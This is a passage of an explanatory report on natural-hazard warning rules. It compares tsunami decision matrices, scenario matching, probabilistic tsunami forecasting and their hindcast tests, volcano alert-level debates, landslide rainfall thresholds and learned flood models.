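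The boundaries between rows in a decision table matter because first estimates of magnitude are imprecise. IOC-UNESCO's accuracy target for magnitude is 0.3 units. The three middle bands of the Mediterranean matrix are half a unit wide, so every earthquake in them lies within 0.25 units of a boundary. A centre can therefore meet the target and still choose the wrong row for any earthquake in these bands.

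Lowering every magnitude threshold by 0.3 would guard against underestimates of that size. However, earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the centre would send about twice as many alerts at each level, including for earthquakes whose magnitude it had measured well.

### What the matrix leaves out

Italy's tsunami alert centre, CAT-INGV, uses the matrix but warns that its alert levels can differ greatly from what happens and can lead to false alarms. Location and magnitude matter a great deal, but the matrix leaves out how the fault moves and the shape of the sea floor along the wave's path. A fault that slips sideways lifts little water, while one that pushes the sea floor upwards can cause a large tsunami at the same magnitude. The shape of the sea floor, especially near the coast, can then amplify or weaken the wave. In tests on past Italian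 events, the matrix gave the right action in only about half the cases.

The centre does not mention error in the magnitude itself, but Amato (2020) notes that the first estimates are often highly uncertain because earthquake and tsunami warnings must be issued quickly. The matrix also covers only tsunamis caused by earthquakes. Of the 66 tsunamis in the Italian catalogue since 1600, Tinti and colleagues count 15 that were caused by a volcano or a landslide or have no known cause.

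The ICG/NEAMTWS guide names alerts by severity alone, although it lists urgency, severity and certainty as properties that an emergency manager needs to know. Two levels of each would give eight types of alert, which the guide considers too many. It drops urgency because every alert in the region calls for immediate action. It leaves certainty out of the name on the grounds that trained recipients can find it in the text and will understand that later messages are more certain than the first.

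This is a reasonable way to keep a message short, but it covers only one kind of uncertainty. "Certainty" in the guide means whether gauges have confirmed a wave. A first message based on a well-measured earthquake and one based on a poor early estimate both count as unconfirmed and have the same name. The guide leaves each country to plan what to do at that stage.

Each country also gets a single alert level, the most severe on any part of its coast. A country with one beach 390 km from the source therefore gets a watch, even if the rest of its coast is much further away. The national centre has to work out which beaches to clear.

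CAT-INGV has been trying out an alternative, PTF, the method that weights thousands of possible sources. PTF can use geologists' knowledge of local faults to estimate which way the sea floor probably moved, and it can account for error in the magnitude.

### The same earthquake under other rules

Centres elsewhere use the same inputs but different thresholds. *Tsunami Warning Decision Support*, a chapter of the *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide* (2007), gives the criteria that the US West Coast/Alaska centre used at the time. For the Pacific coast from California to Alaska, an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 or more triggered a warning covering 350 km, and from magnitude 7.6 the warning covered 1,000 km. For the Atlantic coast of the United States and Canada, the 350 km warning started at magnitude 6.8.

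For earthquakes of magnitude 7.9 or above, the centre used the wave's travel time instead of distance. It put coasts that the wave could reach within three hours under a warning, and those three to six hours away under a watch. A watch is therefore a lower level than a warning in the American system, but the highest level in the Mediterranean matrix. Travel time has the advantage of separating people who must leave at once from those who can wait for a gauge reading.

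The differences are easiest to see with a single shallow earthquake of magnitude 6.9, just offshore.

| Rule | Message |
|---|---|
| Mediterranean, 2010 | Watch within 400 km, advisory beyond |
| North-east Atlantic, 2010 | Advisory within 100 km, information beyond |
| Pacific coast of the US and Canada, 2007 | Information only |
| Atlantic coast of the US and Canada, 2007 | Warning within 350 km |

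Some of this variation has a physical basis, because faults differ from one sea to another. Tinti and colleagues stress that a matrix works only if it suits the local sources. But a centre may also have set a threshold low out of caution, and a reader cannot tell this from the table.

According to the American chapter, this variation also places a large burden on duty staff, who may have to keep track of several sets of criteria during one earthquake. A centre may still depart from the fixed rule and warn only some areas, or none, if local records of past tsunamis and models show no danger in the others.

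### Matching scenarios in Indonesia

Indonesia has less time to issue warnings than most countries, because a tsunami can reach Sumatra, Java or Bali 20 to 40 minutes after an earthquake. National policy requires a first warning within 5 minutes. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, German and Indonesian institutes developed the German-Indonesian Tsunami Early Warning System (GITEWS), a pattern-matching system that searches a library of simulated tsunamis. *Tsunami early warning and decision support* (Steinmetz, Raape and colleagues, 2010) describes the system at the start of its trial service.

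*Handling Uncertainty in Tsunami Early Warning* (Behrens, Klaschka and colleagues, 2008) explains why the system's designers did not rely on a decision matrix. It compares two simulated earthquakes of magnitude 8.5 with the same epicentre near the Mentawai Islands, off Sumatra. In one, the fault broke mostly on the ocean side of the islands, and the city of Padang was hardly affected. In the other, the break extended towards the mainland, and the tsunami devastated Padang. A decision matrix would put both earthquakes in the same row because their magnitude and epicentre are identical, so even a perfect magnitude estimate would not distinguish them.

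GITEWS therefore combines several kinds of measurement. Seismometers locate the earthquake, satellite positioning (GPS) stations show how the ground has moved, and buoys and tide gauges measure the sea. The library contains several thousand scenarios for earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 to 9.0 along the Sunda Arc, the fault zone off Sumatra and Java.

The software compares the measurements with each scenario in four steps:

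1. It calculates how far each measurement is from the value in the scenario. For the epicentre this is simply the distance on the map.
2. It counts a difference as zero if it falls within a set margin of uncertainty.
3. It converts the remaining differences to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It multiplies each one by a weight and adds them up. The total is the mismatch, and 0 is a perfect match.

Suppose a scenario's epicentre is 30 km from the measured one and the margin is 50 km, so the difference counts as 0. The magnitude scores 0.2 and a buoy reading 0.6. If the epicentre has a weight of a half and the other two a quarter each, the mismatch is 0.2.

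The margin for the epicentre can be wide after a large earthquake because faults of many different positions and lengths could have started to break at that point, not because seismologists have trouble finding the epicentre.

Two further numbers measure how much evidence supports a match. Reliability is the share of all stations that have sent data. Skill is the share of those reporting stations whose data the software could compare with a given scenario. If 4 of 20 stations have reported and a scenario includes values for 3 of them, reliability is 0.2 and skill is 0.75. When skill is low, a low mismatch is only weak evidence that the scenario fits.

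The system then lists the scenarios it can barely distinguish. In an example from Behrens and colleagues, seismic data alone left 72 candidate scenarios, and adding one ocean measurement reduced the list to 5. The length of the list is a rough measure of uncertainty, which a matrix does not provide.

Most of that information is lost in the next step. The software can use the single best match, but Steinmetz and colleagues consider this risky so early. They describe a second option, which combines several scenarios and usually takes the worst case. It gives each stretch of coast one wave height and one level: an advisory from 0.1 metres, a warning from 0.5 metres and a major warning from 3 metres. The stored height is the median of the heights at points along the stretch, so parts of it may get higher waves than the level suggests.

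Taking the worst case is better than doubling every forecast, because it adds more caution when the evidence is poor. Poor evidence leaves more scenarios on the list, and a list of 72 will usually include a higher wave than a list of 5. But the rule does not correspond to a known probability threshold. If the scenarios were equally likely, the worst of 72 would have a chance of about 1.4 per cent and the worst of 5 a chance of 20 per cent, though the software does not establish that they are. The reliability score is the share of stations that have reported, not a probability, so a forecast with a score of 0.2 may still be quite accurate.

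In GITEWS, a duty officer makes the decision using four screens, which show the situation, the measurements, the proposed warning levels and the draft messages. The officer can accept, change or reject the proposal, and no message goes out until the officer releases it to the network of BMKG, Indonesia's weather and earthquake agency. This puts GITEWS at the level of automation where a system recommends. It also shows how many people live on each stretch of coast but does not use this in its proposal, so the officer has to weigh the consequences.

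*Decision Support Interface for Tsunami Early Warning in Indonesia* (Friedemann, Raape and colleagues) describes how the interface shows uncertainty to the officer. Missing measurements appear in pale red, and a bar divided into blocks shows the level of certainty for each group of sensors. The designers chose blocks because an earlier study of control rooms had found that people decided slightly faster with categories such as high, medium and low than with percentages. However, an authority with a 5 per cent threshold cannot apply it to a bar with two blocks filled.

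GITEWS changed its recommendation within minutes after an earthquake off northern Sumatra on 6 April 2010. Its first proposal, made 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the earthquake, was an advisory, based on a magnitude of 6.5 and a highest forecast wave of 0.4 metres. Two minutes later the magnitude estimate had risen to 7.5. Steinmetz and colleagues report that the forecast for the coast of Aceh province then rose to 0.8 metres, which is a warning. The tide gauge at Pulau Banyak, an island off that coast, recorded a rise of at most 0.45 metres. The first proposal therefore had the right level for that island, although its magnitude was too low by about a full unit. One gauge does not show what happened along the rest of the coast, and the system used only seismic data, so the event did not test the matching of several sensors.

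GITEWS still needed fixed rules. For earthquakes outside the area its scenarios covered, it used criteria adapted from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center. Inside that area, it treated earthquakes below magnitude 7.0 as too small to cause a destructive tsunami.

### Rainfall thresholds for landslides

Many landslide warnings follow a simpler rule, which applies when rain exceeds a set amount or a set intensity for a given time. Water that soaks into a slope raises the pressure between soil grains and reduces the friction that holds them in place. Faillettaz (2026) notes in *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities* that such thresholds are easy to operate and that authorities have used them successfully in many climates and kinds of terrain.

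Rainfall thresholds, unlike a tsunami matrix, are weak because a centre cannot see inside the slope, where cracks may have been growing for years. It can measure rain fairly well, at least where it has a gauge. But if a rule calls for a warning at 80 mm of rain in a day, a sound slope may hold at 100 mm, which makes the warning a false alarm, and a damaged slope may collapse at 50 mm, which is a missed event. Both can happen when the rainfall figure is correct. Faillettaz rates the ability of thresholds to predict a slope failure as low to moderate and recommends combining them with evidence about the state of the slope.

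Better rain gauges would therefore do little to improve a rainfall threshold for landslides, whereas a faster and more accurate estimate of an earthquake's magnitude would clearly help a tsunami centre. To express the uncertainty about a slope, the authority would need to use past storms on similar slopes to estimate how likely a given amount of rain is to cause a landslide. There may be few such storms to learn from, because thresholds are specific to their sites.

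### The dispute over volcano alert levels

Volcano alert systems have three to six levels, often colour-coded, but most lack the numerical thresholds of a decision matrix. Typical definitions refer to "elevated" unrest or an "increased likelihood" of eruption, and scientists decide when the volcano fits the description. According to *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories, the aviation colour codes are the only international standard. American levels describe what the volcano is doing, while Japanese levels also specify the danger area and the extent of evacuation.

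Papale (2017), in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, argues that scientists should stop using alert levels for volcanoes near cities. A volcano does not change in steps, so dividing its state into levels has no scientific purpose. The levels are useful only because actions depend on them. A volcanologist who raises the level therefore sets off those actions, even where the law leaves such decisions to politicians. The levels' vague definitions make this worse, because they leave scientists to weigh the social consequences on their own. The scale also makes the volcano seem better understood than it is.

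Papale wants volcanologists to give only probabilities, preferably with uncertainty ranges. Civil authorities could then define their own alert levels as probability thresholds. Selva and colleagues propose the same division of labour for tsunamis. Papale accepts that this would be difficult in practice because most observatories have no expert in statistics.

New Zealand has an index of volcanic unrest from 0 to 4, based on thresholds for ten kinds of measurement. Papale welcomes its clarity but objects that it converts observations directly into a state of the volcano without giving any uncertainty, which is also the problem with the tsunami matrix.

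Papale makes exceptions for aircraft and for volcanoes with few people nearby. A simple colour code is enough for aircraft because diverting a flight around possible ash costs far less than losing the plane.

Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, argue that scientists cannot confine themselves to science when they advise people who have to act. They draw on 93 interviews from 2007 to 2009 with staff at the US Geological Survey's five volcano observatories and users of their alerts. Both groups treated a change of alert level mainly as a signal to start talking. Once the scientist in charge had decided on a new level, the observatory telephoned the main agencies in a set order, and officials could use those calls to ask what the data meant and how sure the scientists were. One scientist objected that "you can't just project a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension"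 without losing something.

The interviews also show that the same level can mean different things. Orange could mean that an eruption was about to happen, or that one was already under way but threatened nobody. A pilot from Alaska, where orange usually meant a risk of ash, flew to Hawaii expecting a diversion around Kilauea. The volcano was erupting with only a small plume, and the pilot landed without trouble.

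Fearnley and Beaven conclude that observatories should put their effort into regular contact with local officials rather than standardise the alert levels any further. They share Papale's concern about the position the levels put scientists in, but blame the attempt to fit a complex situation onto a single scale. Agreeing on the level jointly, as Fearnley had earlier proposed, would at least make the social judgement visible.

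Neither paper tests its remedy. Interviews can show how people use alert levels, but not whether local judgement leads to better-timed evacuations. Papale's argument is about roles and does not compare crises with and without probabilities. The existing levels do leave room for improvement. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) examined 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. According to Fearnley and Beaven, it found that only 30 per cent of the warnings before sizeable eruptions between 1990 and 2013 accurately reflected the hazard.

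The two proposals can also be partly combined. An observatory can state a 10 per cent chance of eruption and then explain it at length by telephone, and Papale too wants scientists and officials to work together long before a crisis. They still disagree on whether a scientist's view of the consequences should affect the published level. If it does, an official cannot infer the chance of an eruption from "orange", because the same chance may lead to orange near a city and yellow near a national park. This is a reason to publish the probability separately, even where scientists and officials set the level together.

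### The case for fixed rules

The most obvious strength of fixed rules is speed. An officer can read a matrix in seconds, which matters because a tsunami in the open sea covers more than 13 km every minute. The matrix also needs no scenario library and still works if the computers fail.

Rules also make decisions consistent. Two officers on different shifts who enter the same data for an earthquake get the same alert level, and CAT-INGV says it uses the matrix partly to avoid arbitrary judgements. Consistency matters most when people are tired. *Guidelines for volcano-observatory operations during crises* (Lowenstern, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), which collects advice from a meeting of more than 80 people from 25 countries, recommends checklists so that exhausted staff do not forget an important call, and alarms that notify duty staff when a measurement passes a threshold. With such alarms,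 a small observatory can sometimes avoid staffing its office around the clock. Because the alarms only prompt a person to look at the data, a crude threshold does much less harm than it would in a public warning.

A written rule is also easy to check. The ICG/NEAMTWS guide of 2011 uses the Mediterranean magnitude bands in its Atlantic matrix, where the 2010 version had much higher ones. With these bands, the Atlantic earthquake of magnitude 6.9 would lead to a watch as far as 1,000 km away, instead of an advisory within 100 km. The guide also puts a magnitude of exactly 7.0 in two rows. Whether these were revisions or slips, anyone can find them by comparing two pages. A similar fault in an officer's habits, or in the weights of a matching program, could go unnoticed for years.

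The last advantage of fixed rules is that they protect officers from pressure. Steinmetz and colleagues mention the cultural and hierarchical pressure on the officer who has to decide in the first minutes. A junior officer whose superior does not want to empty the beaches on a holiday weekend can point to the row in the table. The rules also help afterwards. Lowenstern and colleagues advise that scientists can justify their actions in an eruption if they kept records and followed procedures they had agreed before the unrest began.

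These are strong reasons for deciding in advance, but most of them apply equally to a probability threshold that the authority has agreed beforehand. The only clear advantage of a deterministic matrix is its simplicity, which lets an inquiry check it by hand. To check a computed probability, the inquiry would need the software, the weights given to each possible source and the earthquake estimates available at the time, and the centre would have to store all of these for every event.

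## Tests of tsunami warning rules on past earthquakes

A matrix that anyone can check by hand is worth keeping only if its alert levels are usually right. Tsunamis are rare, so researchers test its accuracy with hindcasts, in which they run a warning method on a past earthquake using only the information available in the first minutes and compare its alert levels with the waves that arrived.

Tests on past earthquakes can easily make a method look better than it is. If researchers use the magnitude that seismologists settled on months later, they remove the error in early magnitude estimates, which troubles duty officers most. Testing only earthquakes that caused a tsunami makes the most cautious rule look best, because it can raise almost no false alarms.

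### The matrix and Italy's historical tsunamis

In a 2012 study, Tinti, Graziani and colleagues reproduced the Mediterranean matrix and applied it to past Italian earthquakes. They graded the possible actions from 0 to 3 by the severity of the tsunami. For local, regional and more distant coasts, they then compared the action in the matrix with the one the recorded tsunami would have justified. The matrix's action was adequate in 45 to 55 per cent of cases, too strong in about 37 per cent and too weak in the rest. They judged this performance unsatisfactory.

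Many of these earthquakes happened before seismometers existed, so seismologists had to estimate their magnitudes from records of the damage. These estimates have errors, but not the same kind that a warning centre makes when working in a hurry. The test therefore shows little about how well the matrix works when the first magnitude estimate is poor. It also doesn't show whether another method could have done better with the same information. Selva and colleagues addressed both points in their 2021 paper, which ran PTF and three established methods on the same earthquakes.

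### From one magnitude to thousands of sources

Like the matrix, PTF starts from an earthquake's magnitude and hypocentre (the point underground where the rupture began), but it also uses their margins of error. It represents the magnitude as a bell curve centred on the best estimate. If the seismic software gives a central range of 6.8 to 7.2, the curve peaks at 7.0 and has a standard deviation of 0.2.

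The two simulated Mentawai earthquakes showed that knowing where a rupture began is not enough to tell which way it spread. PTF therefore combines the error in the hypocentre with a second bell curve for where on the fault the rupture began. This second curve has a standard deviation of half the fault's length. For a very large earthquake, the centre of the fault may be more than 100 km from the hypocentre.

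In the first ten minutes, seismologists usually don't know which way the fault slopes or slips. PTF therefore uses NEAMTHM18, a hazard model that contains millions of possible Mediterranean earthquakes and estimates how likely each type is in each place. Earthquakes that push the sea floor upwards get more weight in places where most past earthquakes have done so. The model treats the subduction zones off Calabria, Greece and Cyprus, where one plate slides beneath another, separately from faults elsewhere in the crust.

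The weight of each source is the product of three probabilities: that of its magnitude, that of its position given the magnitude, and that of its slope and slip given both. If these are 20, 5 and 10 per cent, the weight is 0.1 per cent. To save time, PTF drops sources whose magnitude or position is more than two standard deviations from the best estimate, which usually leaves thousands. It then rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100 per cent.

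### From sources to an alert level

PTF looks up the wave from each source in a library of stored simulations. Each simulation covers eight hours and gives the wave height where the sea is 50 metres deep, at points about 20 km apart along the coast. PTF multiplies this height by the fourth root of 50, about 2.66, to estimate the height in water 1 metre deep. A 20 cm wave offshore becomes a 53 cm wave near the beach.

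This conversion ignores the shape of individual bays and harbours, and the simulated faults are simpler than real ones. PTF accounts for both by treating the height from each source as lognormal with a spread of 1.0, as in the vague forecast in the earlier example.

The probability of passing any height x at a coastal point is then a weighted sum over all the sources:

P(wave > x) = Σ P(wave > x | source) × P(source)

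Repeating the sum for many heights gives each point on the coast a curve showing how the probability falls as the height rises. An example with two invented sources shows how this works.

| | Source A | Source B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated wave near the coast | 5 cm | 60 cm | |
| Chance of passing 10 cm | 24% | 96% | 32% |
| Chance of passing 50 cm | 1.1% | 57% | 6.7% |

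In their tests, Selva and colleagues used an information message for waves below 10 cm, an advisory for waves of 10 to 50 cm and a watch for waves above 50 cm. An authority using the median would send only an information message here, because the wave has less than an even chance of exceeding 10 cm. At the 85th percentile, it would issue an advisory. At the 95th, it would issue a watch, because the chance of exceeding 50 cm is 6.7 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold for that percentile.

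### The three rival methods

The test used the Italian alert centre's version of the decision matrix, which is less cautious than the regional one. The matrix uses no simulations, so it would give the same alert level whatever the two sources in the example looked like.

An envelope takes the highest wave at each coastal point from a set of scenarios that fit the earthquake. Selva and colleagues based theirs on a published method from Chile. They added 0.5 to the measured magnitude, then included every scenario within half a fault length of the epicentre. This makes the envelope cautious in two ways, because it assumes a larger earthquake than was measured and takes the worst case. In the example, an envelope that included source B would use its 60 cm and give a watch, even if source B had a weight of 1 per cent.

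The third alternative, the best-matching scenario, uses only the most likely source. In the example this is source A, with a 5 cm wave, so the coast would get an information message. The method ignores the other source, which has a one in ten chance of being the right one. Many tsunami service providers use one or a few best-matching scenarios.

### The earthquakes

Selva and colleagues first examined two earthquakes in detail. The magnitude 6.8 Boumerdes earthquake of 2003 struck the coast of Algeria and damaged boats and harbours across the western Mediterranean. PTF used about 15,000 scenarios and correctly gave most weight to a fault sloping south, although it had no measurement of the slope. The team also tested the method on a far larger rupture, the magnitude 8.8 Maule earthquake of 2010 in Chile. They had to run new simulations because the Mediterranean library does not cover Chile.

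To compare alert levels, they used the Boumerdes earthquake and all twelve earthquakes since 2015 for which the Italian centre had sent an alert message, those with a first magnitude estimate of at least 6.0. They did not select the earthquakes by whether a tsunami followed, and six of the thirteen caused one that gauges could measure. This mix is sensible because most alerts will concern events near the bottom of the scale.

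The evaluation system was in place before two of the earthquakes, both in 2020. These were the magnitude 6.7 Ierapetra earthquake and the magnitude 7.0 Samos-Izmir earthquake, whose tsunami reached up to 3.8 metres above sea level. These two cases are the paper's best evidence because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit them.

### Correct, too high and too low

The team compared alert levels only at coastal points with a measurement. An alert counted as false if its level was higher than the wave justified and as missed if it was lower. Some shares in the table are calculated by subtraction because the published text does not give them.

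| Method | Correct level | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matrix | about 42% | about 55% | about 3% |
| Envelope | about 42% | about 55% | about 3% |
| Best-matching scenario | about 86% | about 3% | 11% |
| PTF, median | about 85% | under 1% | 14% |
| PTF, 99th percentile | about 46% | 53% | under 1% |

At its median, PTF was no more accurate than the single best match. At its 99th percentile, it gave about as many excessive alerts as the matrix. The 80th and 85th percentiles gave intermediate results. PTF's advantage is that an authority can set the balance between missed events and false alarms by choosing a percentile from a single forecast. With the matrix, the envelope and the best match, that balance is fixed and not made explicit. An official who moved from a matrix to a best-matching scenario might welcome the greater accuracy without realising that the new method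 would miss more than three times as many alerts.

The column of correct levels is as poor a guide as accuracy was for the river town, because it includes points where no tsunami came. A system that never issued an alert would have been right at every point for seven of the thirteen earthquakes. If the averages gave each earthquake equal weight, that system would have scored at least 54 per cent, which is more than the matrix achieved.

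The shares that were too low also rise after this correction, because a warning cannot be too low where there was no tsunami. On the same assumption, all the misses came from the other six earthquakes. For those six, the best match was too low at roughly a quarter of the points, the PTF median at about 30 per cent and the matrix at 6 or 7 per cent. For a deadly hazard, those figures are a strong argument against using central estimates.

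A forecast's percentile does not directly give its miss rate. If PTF's probabilities are right, the wave should exceed the median forecast half the time, but only 14 per cent of alert levels were too low, because the wave and the forecast often fell within the same level. For example, a wave of 8 cm exceeds a forecast of 3 cm, but both heights call for an information message.

In the first minutes after the Samos-Izmir earthquake, the magnitude estimate moved back and forth around 7.0, one of the boundaries in the Italian matrix. Just below 7.0, the matrix put 297 coastal points under alert, 29 of them at the watch level. Just above 7.0, it put 1,107 points under alert, 297 of them at the watch level. A change smaller than the measurement error therefore increased the number of watches tenfold. In PTF, such a change only shifts some weight from slightly smaller sources to slightly larger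 ones, so the forecast stays almost the same.

### Testing the probabilities

An official can choose a percentile sensibly only if the probabilities are reliable. For each earthquake with a measured tsunami, Selva and colleagues drew many sources from PTF's weighted set and subtracted the measured waves from the forecast ones at all gauges together. PTF passed if zero lay within the middle 95 per cent of these differences. For earthquakes with no measured tsunami, it passed if it put the chance of a 10 cm wave at the gauges below 5 per cent. PTF passed for Maule and for the other thirteen earthquakes taken together, although some individual forecasts among the thirteen tended to be too high or too low.

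This mainly tests for bias. A forecast that is too vague also tends to pass the first version, because a very wide range of differences nearly always includes zero. A proper test of calibration needs far more than thirteen earthquakes. Having many gauges does not solve this, because all the readings from one tsunami depend on the same rupture.

The Maule data give some reason to think that PTF's ranges are too wide for large earthquakes. Every measurement fell between the 15th and 85th percentiles, a range that should hold only about 70 per cent of outcomes. Selva and colleagues accept that they may have slightly overestimated the uncertainty in this case. If the ranges are too wide, an authority that bases its warnings on a high percentile would get more false alarms than it planned for.

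The Boumerdes forecast, by contrast, underestimated the waves at several gauges in eastern Spain, the Balearic Islands and western Italy. The recorded waves were in the upper tail of the forecast, probably because the shape of the harbours amplified them. Simulations based on the best later models of the fault also missed these peaks. Only a cautious choice such as the 95th percentile of the forecast gave the right alert level in such harbours, so a rough allowance for error can be useful even when nobody can model the cause of the error.

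### Limits of the hindcasts

The Mediterranean has had no earthquake near magnitude 8 since the Italian centre opened, so the table of alert levels covers small and moderate tsunamis. Maule, a single large example from another ocean, is not in the table. It is unknown whether using the 99th percentile would miss fewer than 1 per cent of alerts if the worst Mediterranean tsunamis were repeated.

Some of the agreement is also between PTF and other simulations. Only a few tide gauges recorded the Boumerdes tsunami, many of them at coarse intervals, so the team also compared PTF with waves simulated from published reconstructions of the fault. The simulated waves fitted well within the forecast range, while the real measurements were more scattered. The simulations fairly test whether PTF allows for enough different faults, but like PTF, they don't capture how harbours affect the waves.

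The 2018 hazard model is another possible weakness. Geologists already knew about the Boumerdes earthquake when they compiled it, which may have led PTF to give more weight to the right fault. Selva and colleagues checked for a related problem by repeating their test of fault types on the nine earthquakes that were more recent than the method for predicting fault type, and PTF still passed. But Selva and colleagues had developed PTF themselves, and many of them worked for the institute that runs the alert centre. They also designed the versions of the envelope and best-match methods that they compared with PTF. A trial run by another group, with rival methods tuned by their own developers, would be more convincing.

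All thirteen events were earthquakes. The equations could in principle cover landslides and volcanoes, but a centre would have trouble measuring such a source in time or assembling a library of possible sources. Italy is developing a separate procedure for the volcanic island of Stromboli, with new buoys and beacons to detect the waves. PTF also deals only partly with "tsunami earthquakes", which cause much larger waves than expected from their magnitude.

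### PTF enters service in Italy

The software's undated guide, *PTF readme*, describes PTF as already running in near-real time at the alert centre but still undergoing calibration and external review. In March 2026, it had not yet entered service. *Operativo il sistema PTF dell'INGV, premiato a HPCwire, per la previsione probabilistica* (Adnkronos, 2026) reports that the centre has used it since 5 October 2026 to estimate wave heights and their uncertainty.

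The choice of percentile followed the division of labour that the developers had proposed. Meeting slides from the TOWS-WG Task Team on Tsunami Watch Operations, *NEAMTWS SOPs for Tsunamis Generated by Volcanos* (2026), describe the process. INGV supplied the probabilities, and Italy's civil protection authority asked the national Major Risks Commission to recommend a threshold. The slides give the 98th percentile, which means a coast gets an alert level when the chance of a wave high enough for that level is above 2 per cent. By the cost-loss rule, this makes sense if missing an event does more than 50 times as much harm as issuing an alert.

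Evacuation maps add a further margin. The slides describe zones based on a tsunami with a 2 per cent chance in 50 years, taken at the 84th percentile, with safety factors for the limits of the hazard model and errors in land heights. The alert level is now based on a stated probability, but the evacuation zones still include some caution that nobody has expressed as a probability.

The 98th percentile also depends on rare sources. Selva and colleagues found that dropping sources beyond two standard deviations left the results stable between the 5th and 95th percentiles, but warned that such cuts reduce accuracy most in the tails. If the working version uses the same cut-off, the 98th percentile lies just outside the range they checked.

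Within three weeks of the change, on 23 October 2026, a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in the southern Tyrrhenian Sea, north of Sicily, triggered a tsunami alert. Caridi (2026), in *Terremoto nel Tirreno, revocata l'allerta tsunami dopo la scossa di magnitudo 5.5*, reported an orange alert (an advisory) for Sicily and a green one for the Strait of Messina and Calabria. The authorities later withdrew both. Raffaele Azzaro, an INGV seismologist, said in Il Tempo's *Terremoto in Sicilia, l’esperto dell’Ingv* (2026) that an earthquake of this size could not possibly cause a tsunami in such open, deep water, and called the alert an automatic precaution.

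Either the matrix or PTF could have produced these colours. For an earthquake just above magnitude 5.5, the matrix prescribes an advisory near the source and information further away, and PTF could give the same pattern if set to a high percentile. If PTF set the orange level, it must have computed a chance above 2 per cent of an advisory-sized wave, which is hard to reconcile with Azzaro's certainty. Publishing the probabilities for such events would let outsiders check whether PTF is too cautious for small earthquakes. The centre also scheduled regional exercises with the new method for 5 and 11 November, according to CAT-INGV's news list.

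Elsewhere, PTF is still a research tool. *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for earthquakes at global scale* (Tonini, Volpe and colleagues, 2026) presents a first worldwide prototype, with hindcasts of Maule and of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan. During an emergency, the prototype builds a set of possible earthquake sources and simulates the tsunami from each, which requires a supercomputer. *Dynamic management of uncertainty in rapid tsunami forecasting* (2025) adds a way to revise the probabilities as new seismic and sea-level measurements come in. These revisions help distant coasts most, because the nearest ones may flood before any gauge has recorded the wave.

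### Learned tsunami forecasts

A trained network can replace the slow simulation of water moving over land. Developers run a physical model many times in advance and train the network on the results, so that it can produce a flood map almost at once when an earthquake happens. Oishi, Furumura and Imamura (2026), in *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI*, point out that such networks have so far given a single map with no measure of uncertainty. They consider this dangerous near a great earthquake, because people just outside the predicted edge of the flood may conclude that they are safe. The matrix also gives no measure of uncertainty, but the network's map looks more precise.

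Their remedy is a diffusion model, a type of generative AI that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, guided in this case by the data available so far. Each run starts from different noise and produces a different plausible flood, so repeated runs form an ensemble. In a test on data from the 2011 Tohoku tsunami, the forecasts predicted the depth and extent of the flooding accurately and became less uncertain as more measurements arrived. A test on one tsunami cannot show whether the model's probabilities are well calibrated, or how the model would perform on a rupture unlike those it learned from.

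A learned forecast can come with a range that is the wrong width. *History matching for functional data* (2025) trained an emulator, a fast statistical substitute for a simulator, to reproduce tsunami waves at a deep-ocean gauge in the Indian Ocean. Its 95 per cent ranges contained the simulator's result every time in the test. The paper rightly treats this as a sign that the ranges are cautious rather than exactly calibrated. The emulator was meant to help rule out earthquake sources that did not fit the measurements, and ranges that are too wide rule out fewer of the wrong sources. The test compared the emulator only with a simulator, so it does not measure how closely either matches real waves.

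Fast tsunami forecasts do not always require a trained network. For Cascadia, the subduction zone off the west coast of North America, *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale* (Henneking, Camier and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inference to update a physical model of the tsunami as measurements arrive. A follow-up, *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting in Cascadia from sparse offshore pressure observations* (Henneking, Kutschera and Venkat, 2026), makes probabilistic forecasts from a small number of pressure sensors on the sea floor. Data from sensors close to the source could reduce the uncertainty in a forecast. Until such data arrive, PTF can only quantify that uncertainty.

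## Tests of learned models that forecast floods and weather extremes

Developers train tsunami networks on simulated waves because real tsunamis are rare. Rivers and weather are easier to learn from because gauges and weather stations have measured them every day for decades. A network can therefore train on real records, and researchers can test it on thousands of floods and heatwaves instead of thirteen earthquakes.

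### Holding back part of the record

A large network can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly, because some of the patterns it has fitted occurred only by chance in those years. Developers therefore keep part of the record out of training and test the model on it. They can hold back years, such as by training on 1980 to 2010 and testing on 2011 to 2020. They can also hold back gauges, to test how the model would do on rivers that have none. In cross-validation, they split the gauges into groups, train on all but one, test on that one, and repeat until each group has been left out once.

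Testing a model on a held-back decade of records is fair for ordinary floods but weak for the worst ones. A flood with a 1 per cent chance in any year has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring in that decade, so the score usually measures only how well the model forecasts moderately high water. If such a flood does occur, one correct or missed forecast proves little. Future conditions may also differ from the whole record, because the climate warms or someone builds a dam. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the conditions in which the model is used a distribution shift.

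### Google's river model

The best-known learned flood model comes from Google. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to forecast floods on rivers without gauges. Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and rich countries have far more gauges than poor ones. Conventional models need a long record from each river to set their parameters. Google instead trained one LSTM model on records from 5,680 gauges around the world, totalling about 152,000 years. Those records should include about 1,500 once-in-a-century floods, though one storm can flood many gauges at once.

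*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, a 2023 preprint by Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, describes a model that forecasts floods from the past 365 days of weather over the land that drains to the forecast point, and from the weather forecast for the coming week. The weather data cover rain, snow, temperature, air pressure and two kinds of radiation, with extra rainfall estimates from satellites and rain gauges. The model also uses fixed features of the land, such as its geology. One network processes the past year and passes its internal state, which can carry information about soaked ground or lying snow, to a second network that steps through the week ahead. The developers left out river measurements because many places don't have them in real time.

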